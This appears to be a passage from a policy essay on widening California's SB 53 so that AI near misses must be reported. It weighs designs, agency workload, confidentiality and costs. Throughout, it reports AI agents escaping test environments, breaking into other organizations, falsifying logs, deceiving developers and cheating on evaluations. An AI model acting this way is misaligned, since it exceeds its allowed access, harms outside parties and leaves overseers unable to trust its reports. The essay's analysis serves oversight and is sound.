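An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that developers' test environments are generally weak. If they are weak, it expects at least one escape in half of all months, and if they are strong, in only one month in 20. A developer then reports an escape. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the environments are weak rises to 71%:

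(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

An escape in the next month raises the authority's estimate to 96%, and another the month after raises it to more than 99%. The first report moves the estimate by 51 percentage points and the third by only about three. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them, so they want an agency to have the power to revise the list.

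The test is a poor legal trigger because a developer doesn't know what an authority believes, so it can't tell which events would surprise the authority. The test works better as a way for legislators or an agency to choose specific events to make reportable. Arnold and Llerena also suggest matching the breadth of the trigger to the burden of the report. A brief notice could cover many kinds of event, while the narrow categories in today's laws could trigger more demanding disclosures.

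### What OpenAI and the governor want

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI is concerned about a model that "could bypass" another organization's security and expose confidential data there. The word "could" is broad enough to include near misses. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring and doesn't mention reports to the state, so a developer might comply without telling anyone what it found.

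The proposal closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out much else, including the theft of weights by people and cases where agents deceive their developer during ordinary internal work. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a company's own security controls, but again did not ask for reports when those protections fail. A monitoring duty would still be useful alongside a wider reporting duty, because a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

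Governor Newsom's plans are broader. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, he told the Government Operations Agency to study changes to the state's AI safety laws. One change would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order therefore implies that the law should cover the summer's intrusions. It doesn't mention outsiders stealing model weights.

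The agency's report came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, summarizes the relevant recommendation as "Expand safety incident reporting" but doesn't list the events to add. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the report proposes cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, mentions a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. SB 53 already requires a 24-hour warning, but only for critical safety incidents. If the new limit also covered imminent risks without such an incident, a developer would have to warn the state that terrorists were about to use its stolen model.

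The report also recommends letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model when its developer can't or won't contain it. This makes near-miss reports more valuable, since officials can't order the shutdown of a model they don't know is dangerous. According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers. A stolen copy would usually be on such a server, so the state might have to rely on warning possible victims, which it can do only if it knows about the theft.

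### Four events under each design

The events in the table are invented, and nobody is injured in any of them. Each involves a large developer and a model that every law covers. In the second and third events, the models do not try to deceive the developer. Each cell shows whether the developer would probably have to report the event.

| Design | Thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model | Agents in a hacking test break into another company and read its files | A model leaves its test environment and is stopped at once | An agent falsifies its logs during internal work |
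|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No | No | No | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Yes, until such escapes are well understood | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | No | Monitoring, but no express duty to report | Monitoring if the model could have compromised an outsider | No |
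| Executive order, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Probably | Only if this counts as loss of control |

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act deal best with theft, because it plainly makes a catastrophe more likely. They are less reliable for the falsified logs, because a developer can dispute what one dishonest agent proves. The executive order deals better with model misbehavior than with theft. It responds to the summer of 2026, when models misbehaved but nobody is known to have stolen weights. If the legislature follows the order's wording closely, California could require developers to report a model's one-minute escape but not the theft of its weights, even if the thief keeps a copy for a year.

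Arnold and Llerena's design has the fullest answers in the table, partly because it is the least specific. Any of the four events could surprise an authority, but so could many other events, and critics of wider reporting worry about those.

### Would an agency drown in reports?

The number of known AI incidents is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The OECD's separate count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. These figures cover many kinds of failure and misuse, and most of the incidents would not concern a frontier developer. We can also learn little from them about near misses that are never disclosed outside a company.

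Inside a company, the numbers could be far larger. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt were reportable, a developer might send the state thousands of reports a year about behavior everyone already expects. But Anthropic reviewed its test logs and found only three intrusions into real organizations, so a duty to report only intrusions would produce a handful of reports.

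The workload depends more on which events count as near misses than on the number of developers. Suppose ten developers each report 30 near misses a year, and an official spends two hours sorting each report, or 600 hours in total. If the office then investigates one report in ten for 100 hours each, that adds 3,000 hours, and two full-time employees could do most of the work. If the same developers each reported 3,000 attempts to cheat, sorting alone would take 60,000 hours a year, which would require more than 30 employees.

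A rule should also define what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and California would have learned less from 700 reports than from one good report. Developers could file a single report for events with a common cause and update it when they find more.

Agencies do fall behind. According to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3*, the California bureau that investigates serious workplace accidents has acknowledged that it can investigate only a portion of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases within its jurisdiction each year, and the state is now adding 14 positions. A few hundred AI reports would be a smaller load, but they would require investigators who understand how models work. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Michael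 Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES.

An agency that can't investigate every report can still look for patterns in the rest. It might ignore one failed escape but notice when four companies report escapes through the same software. But a backlog is dangerous if it delays urgent reports, so reports of thefts and ongoing attacks need a separate queue.

### The long dispute over CIRCIA

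Critics of broad reporting can point to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in areas such as energy, water and health care to report significant cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The requirement begins only after CISA issues a final rule specifying who must report and what they must report.

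CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organizations. Businesses objected that it covered too many companies and incidents and duplicated reports they already made to other regulators. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026. By early 2026, almost four years after Congress passed the law, CISA had not issued the final rule.

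This is good evidence that broad reporting laws are difficult to put into practice, but weaker evidence about near misses. CIRCIA expressly excludes occurrences that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardize a computer system or its information, and the objections arose largely because the proposal covered so many companies. SB 53 applies to only a few developers, so even with a longer list of reportable incidents, its reporting system would be far smaller than CIRCIA's.

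CIRCIA's delays are a stronger warning about leaving the definition to an agency. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to refine the list, which is probably necessary because the technology is changing. But if a law takes effect only after the agency finishes its definitions, companies can spend years arguing about them while reporting nothing. A legislature could avoid this by putting a short list of events in the law itself, effective immediately, and letting the agency add or remove events later.

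SB 53 doesn't currently allow this, although its supporters have described it as easy to update. When signing the law, the Governor of California (2025) said the state's Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the department's annual review of definitions doesn't cover "critical safety incident", and only the legislature can change that definition.

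### Can a near miss be defined clearly?

Whether an event is a near miss depends on what could have happened, and people can disagree about that indefinitely. Suppose a model tried 50 passwords on a hospital's server and all of them failed. A developer would say that the server's defenses worked, and an official might say that another password could have succeeded. A company facing fines of up to $1 million can fairly complain if nobody can tell it in advance whether such an event counts as a near miss.

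California's legislature has accepted this kind of uncertainty elsewhere. From January 2027, police and fire departments that respond to workplace accidents must report "serious exposures" as well as injuries, according to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1*, but the law doesn't define a serious exposure. A leak that exposed workers to a dangerous gas could be reportable even if none of them went to hospital. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers often have a reason to read a reporting duty narrowly, while the public agencies covered by this law have little reason to.

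The clearer solution is to list events that a company can recognize without estimating what might have followed, such as a copy of the weights leaving the developer's control or a model entering another organization's system without permission. Hidden log entries are harder to recognize, but investigators can at least compare an entry with what the agent did. Because none of these requires a prediction about a catastrophe, a near-miss duty can be easier to apply in practice than SB 53's deception category. However, a fixed list will miss some dangerous events, such as a model giving useful help with a nerve agent before police intervene.

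Even a duty to report definite events can be worded too broadly, as in SB 53's July 2025 text. To avoid this, a duty to report interference with model weights could apply only to models above the computing threshold, and cover only unauthorized copying by anyone and access by outsiders.

### Costs, secrets and candor

Writing a report takes time from people who are trying to stop the incident. This objection is strongest against the governor's 48-hour deadline, because two days after an intrusion a security team may not know which model was responsible. Arnold and Llerena answer that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the event or when officials request it. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, can have longer deadlines.

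Their approach and the governor's are compatible if the 48-hour report is short. "Someone copied the weights of our newest model on Tuesday, and we are investigating" is enough for officials to act on. Reports of falsified logs can come later, because it can take weeks to tell whether an entry was deceptive or just wrong, and an authority loses little by waiting.

Periodic reports could cover smaller events with less effort. Large developers could add the number and type of recent near misses to the summaries of internal-use risk that they already submit through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A quarterly table of contained escapes would show whether they were becoming more common, but it would arrive too late to help with a stolen model.

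**Sensitive details.** A useful account of an escape explains how the model got out. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and anyone who read a report on it before the software's maker fixed it could have exploited it too. Spies and criminals would want access to a state database of such reports. The exemption from public-records requests offers some protection, and even the copies that go to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

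Keeping reports confidential limits how many people they can protect, so Arnold and Llerena want states to share them with the federal government, allied countries and companies that have the same vulnerability. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A sensible compromise is to keep technical details out of the first notice, send them separately to the people who can fix the flaw, and share only the general lesson more widely.

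Wider reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems. According to CalMatters, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out, in the same week as the November report. Other developers may conclude that a frank report about a failed safeguard will become evidence against them. The same concern applies to reporting injuries, but a company can often avoid discovering a near miss by not checking its logs.

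Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies make reports anonymous and combine them, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. This would work for common events such as contained escapes, but badly for a theft of weights, since officials would need to know which model the thieves had, and with so few frontier developers they could often guess the company anyway. Arnold and Llerena also recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a reporting duty by assessing less. OpenAI's monitoring proposal could serve the same purpose if the law required developers to report what they found.

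These objections justify limiting near-miss reporting but not excluding it. They are weakest against a duty to report stolen weights and intrusions into outside companies, which are rare, recognizable and important. They are stronger against a duty to report every contained escape or false log entry as it happens. Regular summaries would be enough for most of those, though an authority would still need the power to ask for details when a summary included something alarming.

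### Will California change the law?

Newsom announced on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to enact "full incident reporting", so the proposal could survive even if it doesn't pass before Newsom leaves. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

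Newsom also plans an executive order that would let state agencies prepare for the new rules before they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The order could help Cal OES hire staff and design new forms, but it could not add to the events that companies must report, because the statute defines them.
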